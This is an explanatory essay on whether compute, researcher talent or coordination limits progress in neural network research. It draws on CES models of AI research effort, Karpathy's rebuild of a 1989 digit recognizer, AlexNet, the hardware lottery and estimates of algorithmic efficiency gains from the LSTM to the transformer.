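# What limits progress in neural network research: compute, talent or shared coordination

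## What it means for an input to limit research

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In each step of training, the program makes a prediction, a formula scores the error, and a rule shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in large quantities of text. Research on neural networks is the search for changes that produce a better model from the same amount of calculation, or an equally good model from less.

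Neural network research needs chips to run experiments, people to decide which experiments to run, and a way for them to share and combine their findings. Researchers disagree about which of these limits progress. The answer bears on how much a laboratory with few chips can achieve, and on whether a large supply of automated researchers would speed up progress or just wait for hardware.

One answer is that progress on core architectures, the basic layouts of neural networks, is now limited mainly by people's ability to refine details together. On this view, the transformer, introduced in 2017 and used in most large language models since, is good enough that the remaining work is in its details, and researchers mainly lack a way to test those details against each other and keep the ones that help. The claim would be wrong if most gains came from new architectures, if more chips would help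 the field more than better teamwork, or if skilled people working separately did just as well.

### What researchers change, and how they check it

Researchers judge a language model first by its validation loss, its average error on text that they kept out of training. They withhold this text because a model can do well on its training text by memorising it. The loss scale is logarithmic. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight chips, has a target loss of 3.28. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27, on a geometric average.

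The architecture of a network is the set of operations it applies and the way they connect. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and an attention step in each layer lets every token draw on earlier ones. A new architecture would replace that layout, while a refinement changes a detail within it. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an account by one of the contest's participants, describes a typical refinement. Some parts of the attention step end up only looking at the previous token, which takes more computation than such a simple task needs. The participant kept the transformer but added a small component that mixes a fraction of the previous token, 7% on average, directly into the current one. This saved an estimated 1.5 seconds in a run of under three minutes.

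Researchers can replace the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights, without changing the network. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a track of the same contest in which entrants try to reach the target loss in fewer training steps. They may change only the optimizer, its schedules, the initial weights and some other settings.

### Compute, talent and coordination

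Compute is the amount of calculation that chips perform. Researchers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Research compute is the part used for experiments, rather than for the final training run of a released model or for serving users. For example, to compare six settings of a new component, a team has to train the same small model six times, or more to rule out luck.

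Talent is the number and skill of researchers, including their judgement about which experiments should get the compute. A speedrun participant noticed that the model predicted an odd web address perfectly the second time it appeared, and worked out how the last layer did this. That finding led to an improvement in how far back the attention step reaches. More chips would not have given the participant the idea to investigate that prediction.

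Coordination is the shared code, data, tests and working practices that let people divide research, check it and combine the results. In the speedrun, one person added a more accurate calculation to the optimizer, and another reshaped blocks of weights so that the chips exchanged less padding. Both changes went into a single public script that the next entrant could build on. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, considers such public challenges especially useful records of cumulative progress.

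### The meaning of "limits"

An input limits progress when a small increase in it would speed progress much more than a small increase in the others would. Chips and people are hard to compare, so increases are usually measured in percentages. Economists measure the effect as an elasticity, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more compute speeds research by 0.8% and 1% more researchers speed it by 0.1%, compute limits research. If the figures are 0.5% and 0.4%, neither limits it in any useful sense. Where to draw the line between those cases is a matter of judgement.

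Cunningham and colleagues also propose ways to find out. A laboratory could give its teams random amounts of staff and compute and measure the effect on their progress, but this would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

An input can be necessary for research without limiting it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave an example in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced. Karpathy recalled that in about 2011 progress felt constrained by ideas, and he was not sure what he would have done with a computer ten times bigger. By 2024 he would have known exactly what to do with it. Computers were necessary at both dates, but on his account they limited progress only at the later one. A researcher's memory of how the field felt is weak evidence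 about 2011, and Karpathy had larger models in mind at least as much as more experiments. Still, the example shows that what limits research can depend on the date.

An input's share of research spending is a better guide to how much it limits research than whether the research requires it, provided the laboratory chooses its mix of inputs well. Suppose a laboratory spends 70% of its research budget on compute and 30% on salaries. If that is the cheapest mix for the research it does, and if doubling both inputs would double its research effort, then 1% more compute yields 0.7% more effort and 1% more staff yields 0.3%. Cunningham and colleagues derive this equality between spending shares and elasticities, and they note that it weakens when a firm chooses its mix badly, because the shares then reflect only what its managers believe. At the cheapest mix, the laboratory has no special reason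 to spend its next dollar on compute, because a dollar buys the same extra effort either way. The method hardly works for coordination. A public code repository costs its users almost nothing, so its share of their budgets is near zero however much it speeds up their work.

### A formula for chips and researchers

Elasticities describe a single moment. What happens when one input grows and the other does not depends on how easily one can stand in for the other. Economists often describe this with a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI laboratories. Research effort F depends on research compute K and labour L:

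F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements: more of one is of limited use without more of the other, as with lorries and drivers. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is exactly 1, the exponent ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, so its limit, K^γ × L^(1−γ), is used instead.

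Whitfill and Wu give a plausible argument for each case. Researchers with time to think can design better experiments and so need fewer of them, which would make people a substitute for chips. But ideas eventually have to be tested, and if the tests that matter are large, more thinking can't replace them.

If K and L both start at 1 and γ is 0.5, F also starts at 1. Hiring ten times as many researchers without buying chips raises L to 10 and leaves K at 1. With σ at 0.83, ρ is −0.2, so L^ρ falls from 1 to 10^(−0.2), which is 0.63. The average of 1 and 0.63 is about 0.815, and raising that to the power −5 gives 2.8, so ten times the researchers produce 2.8 times the effort. As the number of researchers grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and F approaches 0.5^(−5), which is 32, so adding researchers cannot raise effort beyond 32 times its starting level unless compute also grows.

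Research effort relative to the start, with compute unchanged and γ = 0.5:

| σ | ρ | Twice the researchers | Ten times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4 | 1.17 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.77 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 3.16 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 1.47 | 4.61 | no ceiling |

The value 0.83 corresponds to the lower end of the range that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats as most likely for AI research, and 2.58 is one of two conflicting estimates by Whitfill and Wu. Effort also approaches the ceiling of 32 slowly. At σ = 0.83, a thousand times as many researchers give about 10 times the effort, and a million times as many give about 24 times.

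The question is hard to settle by observation because very different values of σ can give similar results. In the column for twice the researchers, the results for σ = 0.83 and σ = 2.58 differ by only 5%, although the first case has a hard ceiling and the second has none. Forethought similarly warns against borrowing values of σ from other industries, because economists often estimated them where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two. Values also can't be freely carried over from one model of AI research to another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same function with σ below 1, but it applies the function to combinations of research tasks, and the value is an assumption.

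A low σ does not by itself mean that compute limits research today. At the example's starting point, 1% more compute raises effort by γ%, whatever σ is. The example sets γ at 0.5, so it assumes that the two inputs matter equally at that point. Once the laboratory has ten times as many researchers, at σ = 0.83, another 1% of compute adds 0.61% to effort and another 1% of researchers adds 0.39%. At σ = 0.2, almost all of the gain comes from compute.

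The ceiling depends heavily on that starting assumption. With σ still at 0.83, a γ of 0.9 lowers the ceiling from 32 to 1.7, and a γ of 0.1 raises it to 100,000.

A commenter on the forum version of Forethought's essay, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, challenged the assumption that the inputs are in balance by imagining two worlds. One has today's chips but a single slow researcher, Bob. The other has today's researchers, but their only computer is a man with an abacus. Someone in Bob's world who made this assumption would conclude that billions of superhuman researchers could speed up progress only a few times over. That conclusion would be wrong, because real laboratories already move far faster than Bob could.

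The essay's author replied that balance is a fair assumption for present laboratories, though not for Bob's. Companies pay top researchers very high salaries, and researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input can be close to worthless at the margin. But the author conceded that compute for experiments had grown by around eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and labour by far less, so with a low σ one of the two should have become a hard bottleneck by now. The defence of equal weights seems reasonable, but it rests on salaries and requests for chips, not on a measured elasticity.

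### Why coordination is missing from the formula

F has no term for coordination. Suppose two teams of five people, with equal sets of chips, test the same twenty ideas because neither knows about the other. Together they have twice the K and L of one team, so F doubles, but the second team finds nothing new and at best checks the first team's results.

Whitfill and Wu's full equation leaves some room for this. The quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

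θ × A^φ × F^λ

where θ is a general productivity factor, φ describes whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder, and λ, which is at most 1, is a penalty for working in parallel. Duplicated work would push λ below 1. But λ is a constant in the equation, while the claim about refinement is that people can change how much effort they waste, by sharing code and agreeing on tests. Better teamwork could just as well appear as a higher θ, mixed in with everything else that makes researchers productive. A slowdown, for its part, need not point to a shortage of any input, since φ alone can produce one when good ideas get harder to find.

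Coordination can't be increased by a measured amount such as 1%, so the test of whether it limits research has to be cruder than the test for chips or people. The test is to change how people share their work, while keeping the chips and people the same, and see whether progress speeds up. Real cases rarely meet these conditions, because a successful shared project attracts more people, who bring their own compute.

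### Compute-equivalent gain

The most common measure of algorithmic progress is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old method takes 100 units of compute to reach a validation loss of 3.28 and the new one takes 40, the gain is 100/40, or 2.5. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) applies the measure to improvements that developers add after training. It compares a small model that has the improvement with a larger model that lacks it and performs worse, then calculates the gain from the difference in their training compute.

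In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) let the gain from a new method vary with scale. They write it as a function f(C), such that the new method with C/f(C) units of compute matches the old method with C units. If f is 2.5 at 100 units and 10 at 10,000 units, the new method needs only 1,000 units to match the old one at 10,000, and a test on small models would miss most of that benefit.

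Scale-dependent gains of this kind complicate the claim about refinement. A yearly rise in efficiency may look like the result of many small improvements when it comes from one old invention that yields more on larger computers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises this possibility, and adds that much of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from better data. Gundlach and colleagues also found that improvements in combination gained less than the product of their separate gains, which fits the claim better. Researchers therefore can't work out the value of a set of refinements by multiplying results from separate papers, and have to train a model that combines them.

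*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that fitting a program to particular hardware can cut the cost of training without changing the FLOP count, so this measure misses such improvements. Prices include them, but also include gains from better hardware. Karpathy, in a note that Willison (2026) reproduced, calculated that the cost of matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, from roughly $43,000 to $73. He traced many of the most recent improvements to the speedrun's shared code. But the original run used Google's 2019 chips and the new one used Nvidia's H100s, so the figure combines the effects of better methods and better hardware.

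## A 1989 neural network retrained on modern hardware

The effects of methods and hardware are easier to tell apart in a network much older and smaller than GPT-2. In the 2022 blog post *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*, Karpathy rebuilt a digit recognizer from 1989 and trained it on his laptop. He then improved it with methods researchers had developed since, partly for fun and partly as a case study of how the field progresses.

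### The original and the copy

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes the network. Karpathy believes it is the earliest practical application of a neural network trained end to end by backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards from the error to find how each weight should change. It was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image to detect the same stroke wherever it appears. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training went through all the images 23 times and took three days on a Sun workstation. The network misread 102 of the test images, or 5%.

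Karpathy's copy trained in about 90 seconds on the main processor of a MacBook Air, roughly 3,000 times as fast as the original, and misread 82 of 2,007 test images. The copy is approximate. The original images have probably disappeared, so he shrank digits from MNIST, a larger public collection, to the same size. The 1989 paper doesn't fully describe the wiring between two layers, so he had to guess part of it, and he used a simpler optimizer. His later changes should therefore be compared with the copy's 82 errors, not the original's 102.

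### Thirty-three years of methods

Karpathy kept the size and basic layout of the network and changed its details in four steps. He first changed the loss formula. The 1989 network had ten outputs, one per digit, and training pushed the correct one towards +1 and the others towards −1. He switched to cross-entropy, which treats the outputs as probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct digit. The network then classified every training image correctly but did no better on the test images, which means it was memorising the training set.

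Next he replaced the optimizer with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight and, at its usual settings, also shrinks the weights slightly. In the third step he shifted the training images by up to one pixel, so that the network saw slightly different versions of each digit. In the last step he added dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's internal values during training so that it cannot rely too much on any one of them. He also replaced the function that each neuron applies to its input, the S-shaped tanh, with ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. He confirmed that switching to ReLU alone brought little improvement.

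| Version | Passes over the training images | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
| with cross-entropy loss | 23 | 87 |
| and AdamW | 23 | 72 |
| and shifted images | 60 | 43 |
| and dropout with ReLU | 80 | 32 |

The methods cut the errors by about 60%, and all of them are refinements. The one new architecture that Karpathy tried, a miniature image transformer with about as many weights and calculations, did worse than the convolutional network. This gives some support to the claim about refinement, but a network with only 9,760 weights is a poor test of new architectures. Karpathy pointed out that many later inventions, such as the residual connection (a shortcut that carries a layer's input past the layer), only become relevant in much larger models.

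Karpathy's exact numbers need some caution because he reported one run per setting and judged every change on the same test images. With a fresh set of 2,007 images, chance alone would typically have moved a count of 82 by about nine. The step from 82 to 87 is within that range, but the fall to 32 is far too large to be chance. Hindsight is a bigger problem, because Karpathy already knew which methods had survived three decades of trials, while a researcher in 1989 would have had to find them among many that failed.

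### What more data and faster hardware added

More data helped less than better methods. Increasing the training set from 7,291 images to 50,000, without the new methods, cut errors from 82 to 54. Adding the new methods cut them to 24. On the original dataset, the new methods alone removed 50 errors, and the larger dataset then removed only eight more. Shifting the training images had probably already provided some of the benefit of adding new images.

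Karpathy concluded that a larger dataset would have been an effective way to improve the system in 1989, though it would have required labelling more images. Training would also have taken almost three months at the speed of the Sun workstation. His run on the larger dataset made 100 passes, with five million presentations of an image, about 30 times as many presentations as in the original run.

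The new methods also required more computation. The last two steps removed 40 of the 50 errors but raised the number of passes from 23 to 80, which Karpathy estimated would have stretched the training time in 1989 from three days to almost twelve. If time grows in proportion to passes, the five runs in the table would have taken the workstation 27 days, while his laptop could do them in under 14 minutes. He also ran checks and tried ideas that failed, each of which would have taken days in 1989. Even at the original scale, then, methods and hardware can't be fully separated, because the improvements came from knowledge that researchers gather by running experiments, which were slow on the hardware of 1989.

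After these changes, Karpathy began to run out of easy ideas. Further gains would probably have needed a larger network, and he wrote that if he had travelled back to 1989, he would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer.

### AlexNet and the upper bound

In a forum post about the exercise, *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy argued that computing infrastructure and the software ecosystem had set an upper bound on progress for decades. His example was AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012, whose architecture and training algorithm LeCun would have recognised in 1989. Karpathy was therefore inclined to credit the advance to the thousands of engineers who had made chips faster, hard drives bigger and graphics chips programmable, and to those who built the services that made collecting and labelling the images possible. He described the work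 of AlexNet's three creators as the "final assembly".

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with 1.2 million labelled photographs for training. An answer counted as wrong if the correct category was not among the network's five best guesses. AlexNet was wrong 15.3% of the time and the runner-up 26.2%. It had 60 million weights, about 6,000 times as many as the 1989 network, and trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. The team wrote that the cards' memory and the training time they could tolerate were the main limits on the network's size, and that they could get better results just by waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets. This is good evidence that compute limited this line of research in 2012, since it comes from the people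 who ran the experiments.

Methods also helped make AlexNet possible, which makes it harder to give the engineers most of the credit. In one test reported in the same paper, a network with ReLU reached a given training error six times as fast as one with tanh, much as if it had run on a faster chip. The team wrote that they could not have experimented with networks this large without ReLU. Dropout, which was new at the time, and training on altered copies of the photographs kept the network from memorising its training set.

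The hardware also doesn't explain why this team won, because its two cards were consumer products for video games that the other entrants could have bought. LeCun (2019) recalls in *Deep Learning Hardware* that groups at Microsoft, Stanford and elsewhere had already run convolutional networks on graphics chips, but that Krizhevsky's program was efficient for very large and deep ones. The historian Hsu (2025) writes in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom. Karpathy's upper bound can explain why nobody built AlexNet in 1995, but skill and persistence seem to have made the difference among people who had access to the same cards in 2012.

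### The hardware lottery

Karpathy's argument is mostly about how much computing was available. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that the kind of computing also matters. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that doesn't suit the available chips and software can look like a bad idea for decades.

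Her main example is neural networks. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but the standard processor handled instructions largely one after another and exchanged data with memory through a single narrow channel. Neural networks consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which run slowly on such a processor. Graphics processing units, or GPUs, were designed to draw images, so they perform many simple calculations at once. In the 2000s researchers began to use them for neural networks. Hooker compares two experiments to show how much suitable hardware mattered. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

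When Karpathy moved the 1989 network to an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU, it trained more slowly than on his laptop. The network was tiny and learned from one image at a time, so it probably left most of the chip idle. He estimated that training on all the images at once would be about 100 times faster, but that would require changing the method to suit the chip.

As Hooker acknowledges, the lottery argument is hard to test because nobody can rerun history to see whether a neglected idea would have succeeded on other hardware. The chips that were built for neural networks give mixed evidence. In the early 1990s, LeCun's group at Bell Labs had a chip called ANNA that ran convolutional networks about 500 times as fast as the best workstations. LeCun says the chip came close to commercial use, but the group dropped it for software on more ordinary processors. The speedup was for running networks,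 not training them, so ANNA would not have shortened the three days of training. Still, a chip that suited the idea very well was not enough to make the idea win. LeCun attributes the later success of GPUs to their being widely available, programmable and well supported by software.

The lottery also complicates the claim that only refinements to existing architectures remain. Chip makers now design for the operations that existing neural networks use most. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could lead the field to focus even more on transformers and neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which lack efficient hardware. If so, refinements may outperform new architectures partly because the chips are designed for existing ones. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would also give manufacturers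 a reason to build them.

### From 1989 to the present

All this is strong evidence that neural networks needed much more compute than researchers had in 1989, but weak evidence about what limits research now. A factor of 3,000 between a workstation and a laptop does not show how much 1% more chips would add to research at a laboratory that already has a great many.

Karpathy extended his lessons to the future, explicitly assuming that they hold at any date. On that assumption, a visitor from 2055 could roughly halve the error of a 2022 model by changing its details, but would need a larger computer to reduce it further. Both refinement and compute could therefore limit progress, and the exercise doesn't show which is scarcer. Karpathy returned to the exercise in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and emphasized compute less. He said that data, hardware, software and algorithms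 all have to improve together and that their contributions have been "surprisingly equal", though this was his impression and not a measurement.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* argues the opposite, that scale has mattered most to AI progress, because training with more compute, power and data has consistently produced better systems. But this argument is mainly about the size of training runs, and a larger final run can give a laboratory a better model even if its research is short of good ideas.

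### Shared work inside the hardware

Karpathy's upper bound has two parts, computing infrastructure and the software ecosystem, and the second is largely coordination. He wrote his copy in PyTorch, a free library that performs backpropagation automatically, so a researcher only has to describe the network. He tested it on MNIST, which other people had collected and published. The 3,000-fold speedup also depended partly on software. Karpathy noted that it might have been larger if PyTorch had yet been able to use all of his laptop's chip, including its graphics processor.

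LeCun's team had a comparable tool in the 1980s. He and Léon Bottou began writing a neural network simulator called SN in 1987, and the team used it to build the 1989 network. Their employer did not release it as open source until 2002, when, LeCun recalls, few people were still interested in neural networks. He attributes the field's loss of popularity in the mid-1990s to slow computers, a shortage of tasks with affordable labelled data, the effort of writing a simulator, and institutions' reluctance to share their software. An earlier release of SN would have saved other groups from having to build the same tool, and more of them might have stayed in the field. It would not have produced AlexNet in 1995, because training even a simple convolutional network could take weeks at the time.

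Sharing improved a lot after 2012. The AlexNet team published its code, and LeCun writes that within two years almost everyone in computer vision was using convolutional networks. He attributes the record results to better methods, larger datasets and cheap GPUs, and says others could repeat them because open-source libraries contained the engineering tricks that made the networks work. AlexNet's result also came from a contest on a public benchmark, which made it hard for sceptics to dismiss.

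Much of a chip's usefulness still depends on shared software. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) ran a sample of functions from three popular machine learning libraries on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. On the TPUs, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed partly or completely, against 8% on the GPUs. Of the PyTorch functions that ran on both, 81% were more than ten times slower on the TPUs. JAX, a library designed with TPUs in mind, had a failure rate of only 3% on them. The versions tested are now old, and the rates have probably changed. But in 2023, a laboratory with many TPUs and all its code in PyTorch had much less usable compute than its number of chips would suggest.

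## From the LSTM to the transformer: which inventions made training cheaper

Karpathy's exercise compared details within a single small architecture. Language models allow a broader comparison, because the field replaced its main architecture around 2017, kept changing details afterwards, and used more compute for training almost every year. Several groups have tried to estimate how much each kind of change reduced the compute needed to reach a given performance.

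### The two architectures

Before 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a memory, which is a list of numbers, from each token to the next. At each step, gates control how much of the old memory to erase, how much new information to write and how much of the updated memory to use for the prediction. The gates help the network keep information for longer than earlier designs could, but that information has to fit in a fixed-size memory. The network also can't start on the hundredth token until it has finished the ninety-ninth, which makes it hard to use a GPU's full capacity.

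A transformer's attention steps read earlier tokens directly, so it needs no running memory. Since the whole training text is available from the start, the network can process every position at once. But the computation required for attention grows with the square of the text's length. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, argue that this overhead makes transformers a poor choice at low compute, and they cite earlier research in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scales.

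Sanderson and colleagues also estimated the transformer's compute-equivalent gain from the translation results in the 2017 paper that introduced it. On English to German, the best earlier system took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and the smaller of the two transformers did slightly better with 3.3 × 10^18, about 23 times less. On English to French, the larger transformer matched a system of the same design as that earlier one with about 52 times less compute. These ratios cover only FLOP, so they don't reflect that a transformer's calculations are also easier to spread across a chip.

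### The estimate of 22,000

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how fast training became cheaper overall. They collected usable results for 231 language models on standard test texts and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss L from its number of weights N, the number of tokens D in its training text, and the date:

L = A/(N × e^(at))^α + B/(D × e^(bt))^β

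The exponents α and β describe how much a larger network and more text reduce the loss. The rates a and b describe how much more effective each weight and each token becomes with each year t. If a is 0.5, for example, a network with 100 million weights performs like one with 165 million weights from a year earlier.

The fit implied that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues extended the trend over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, which gives a little over fourteen halvings and makes training about 22,000 times more efficient. (Gundlach and colleagues quote this figure but date it from 2012.) The compute developers used grew about a million-fold over the same nine years, so even on this estimate compute contributed more than better methods did.

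Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive, and they didn't find even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data. Their formula also assumes that better methods help small and large models by the same factor. When they let the exponents change over time, so that the gain could depend on scale, the formula predicted the results almost as well, so they couldn't tell from the data which kind of progress had taken place. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later estimate based on many benchmarks, had the same problem because too few of its models covered a wide enough range of compute.

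Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more basic objection. The formula treats all laboratories as equally good in a given year, but a laboratory decides how much text to train on after seeing how well its methods work. The fit can therefore attribute an effect of the methods to the text, or the reverse. Controlled experiments gave a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave 0.04. The yearly rate of progress has β in its denominator, so a β nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Dividing the rate by nine across the whole trend would reduce 22,000 to about 3.

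Whitfill offered the factor of nine only as a first pass, because the two estimates of β could differ for many other reasons. The bias could also go in the opposite direction if the laboratories with the best methods use the most text. In simulations where the true rate of progress was 45% a year, the fitted rate ranged from 16.5% to 93%, depending on how the quality of a laboratory's methods was related to the amount of text it used. An estimate this sensitive to that relationship can't show whether progress came from many refinements or from a few large inventions.

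### Undoing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tested the inventions directly by building a transformer of 3.6 million weights with current components, then reverting or replacing one component at a time. For each version, they adjusted the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. A model with this loss predicts poorly, giving the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 200.

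| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the values before each layer's main operation, not after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer in place of SGD, an older and simpler rule | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order in place of the 2017 method | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU in place of GeLU as the function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Different schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

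Together, the changes improved efficiency even less than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer that reverted four kinds of component to roughly their 2017 form. Multiplying the gains measured for each component separately implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. When they included the switch from the LSTM, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7, while the measured gain was 7.9. They attribute the gap to how well components work together. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates what each part contributes.

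How much the gains overlap depends on whether they are measured from fitted curves or from individual training runs. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across several model sizes. Individual runs give 2.7 and 5.9, and 2.7 is not far below the predicted 3.55. Either way, the refinements in the experiment give only a small combined gain. Sanderson and colleagues similarly found in their own tests on small models that the changes they expected to help at every scale gave a combined gain of at most 3.5.

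Some improvements are hard to test on such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers. These were factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts layers, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token, about 3 for better training data, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives a total of about 76. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is roughly 290 times larger.

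### A gap that widens with compute

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and transformers of 1.6 to 29 million. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. For each architecture they fitted the curve

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α came out at 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 19% of the avoidable loss in a modern transformer and about 14% in an LSTM.

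The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 budgets gives a gain of about 77 times. The curves' exponents imply that the gain grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

The modern and retro transformers had nearly the same exponent (0.093 and 0.089), and Gundlach and colleagues concluded that the refinements between them helped by about the same factor at every scale. This slightly understates the refinements' benefit. Extending the difference in exponents over seven orders of magnitude, as they did with the LSTM, roughly doubles the refinements' gain, whereas the LSTM gap grows by a factor of about 500 over the same range.

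### How one invention can look like many

Suppose a field adopts a new architecture in year 0 and invents nothing afterward, while its training budget quadruples every year. Suppose also that the new architecture's advantage doubles each time compute quadruples.

| Year | Compute used | Compute the old architecture would need | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 80 | 20 |
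| 2 | 16 | 640 | 40 |
| 3 | 64 | 5,120 | 80 |

Someone who compares each year's model with the old architecture would conclude that methods double in efficiency every year, although nobody has changed them since year 0. With a fixed budget, the gain would have stayed at 10. If they used the year-0 architecture as the baseline instead, they would find no progress in methods.

The budgets in this example grow at a realistic rate, since the compute used for notable models has risen about 4.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers relative to different baselines. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

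Cunningham and colleagues, who accept the finding, describe an extreme version with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only as long as A is below T. If training compute stopped growing at 10 units, capability could never exceed 100, however many discoveries researchers made afterwards.

### Dividing compute between model size and text

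A second change, in how developers split compute between network size and training text, also brought larger gains at larger scales and didn't alter the architecture. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so on a fixed budget a larger network means less text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of the budget on size. With 100 times the compute, their rule makes the network about 29 times larger and the training text only 3.5 times longer. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, which here means about tenfold each. Researchers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model Hoffmann's team trained to demonstrate it.

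Later researchers traced the error in the earlier rule partly to the small size of the models it was based on. At small scales the two rules lead to similar results. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives only about a 1.2-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, but a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as the typical budget of 2023. The calculation assumes that developers switched from the earlier rule to the later one, but for many models outsiders don't know which rule the developers used.

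Chinchilla scaling is a refinement, since it only corrects a training recipe, but finding it took a lot of compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake in the earlier recipe lasted until 2022 because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and because exposing it required a series of expensive runs.

### What this means for refinement

Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the changes together made training at 2023 budgets about 3,360 times as efficient as it would have been with LSTMs. Because the gains multiply, they used logarithms to calculate each change's share of the total.

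| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer scaled by the 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| From the 2020 rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 12% |

The first two rows make up the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to changes whose gain depends on scale. The last row is roughly the 1.33 from the measured refinements multiplied by the 2 for mixture-of-experts layers.

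If this is right, the details that researchers added to the transformer up to 2023 contributed little compared with the transformer itself, and most of the transformer's value came from larger compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods gave a total gain of perhaps a factor of 20 at 10^16 FLOP, less than the hardware improvement expected from Moore's law over ten years. This is evidence against the idea that architectures improve mainly through researchers refining details together, at least in the decade they studied.

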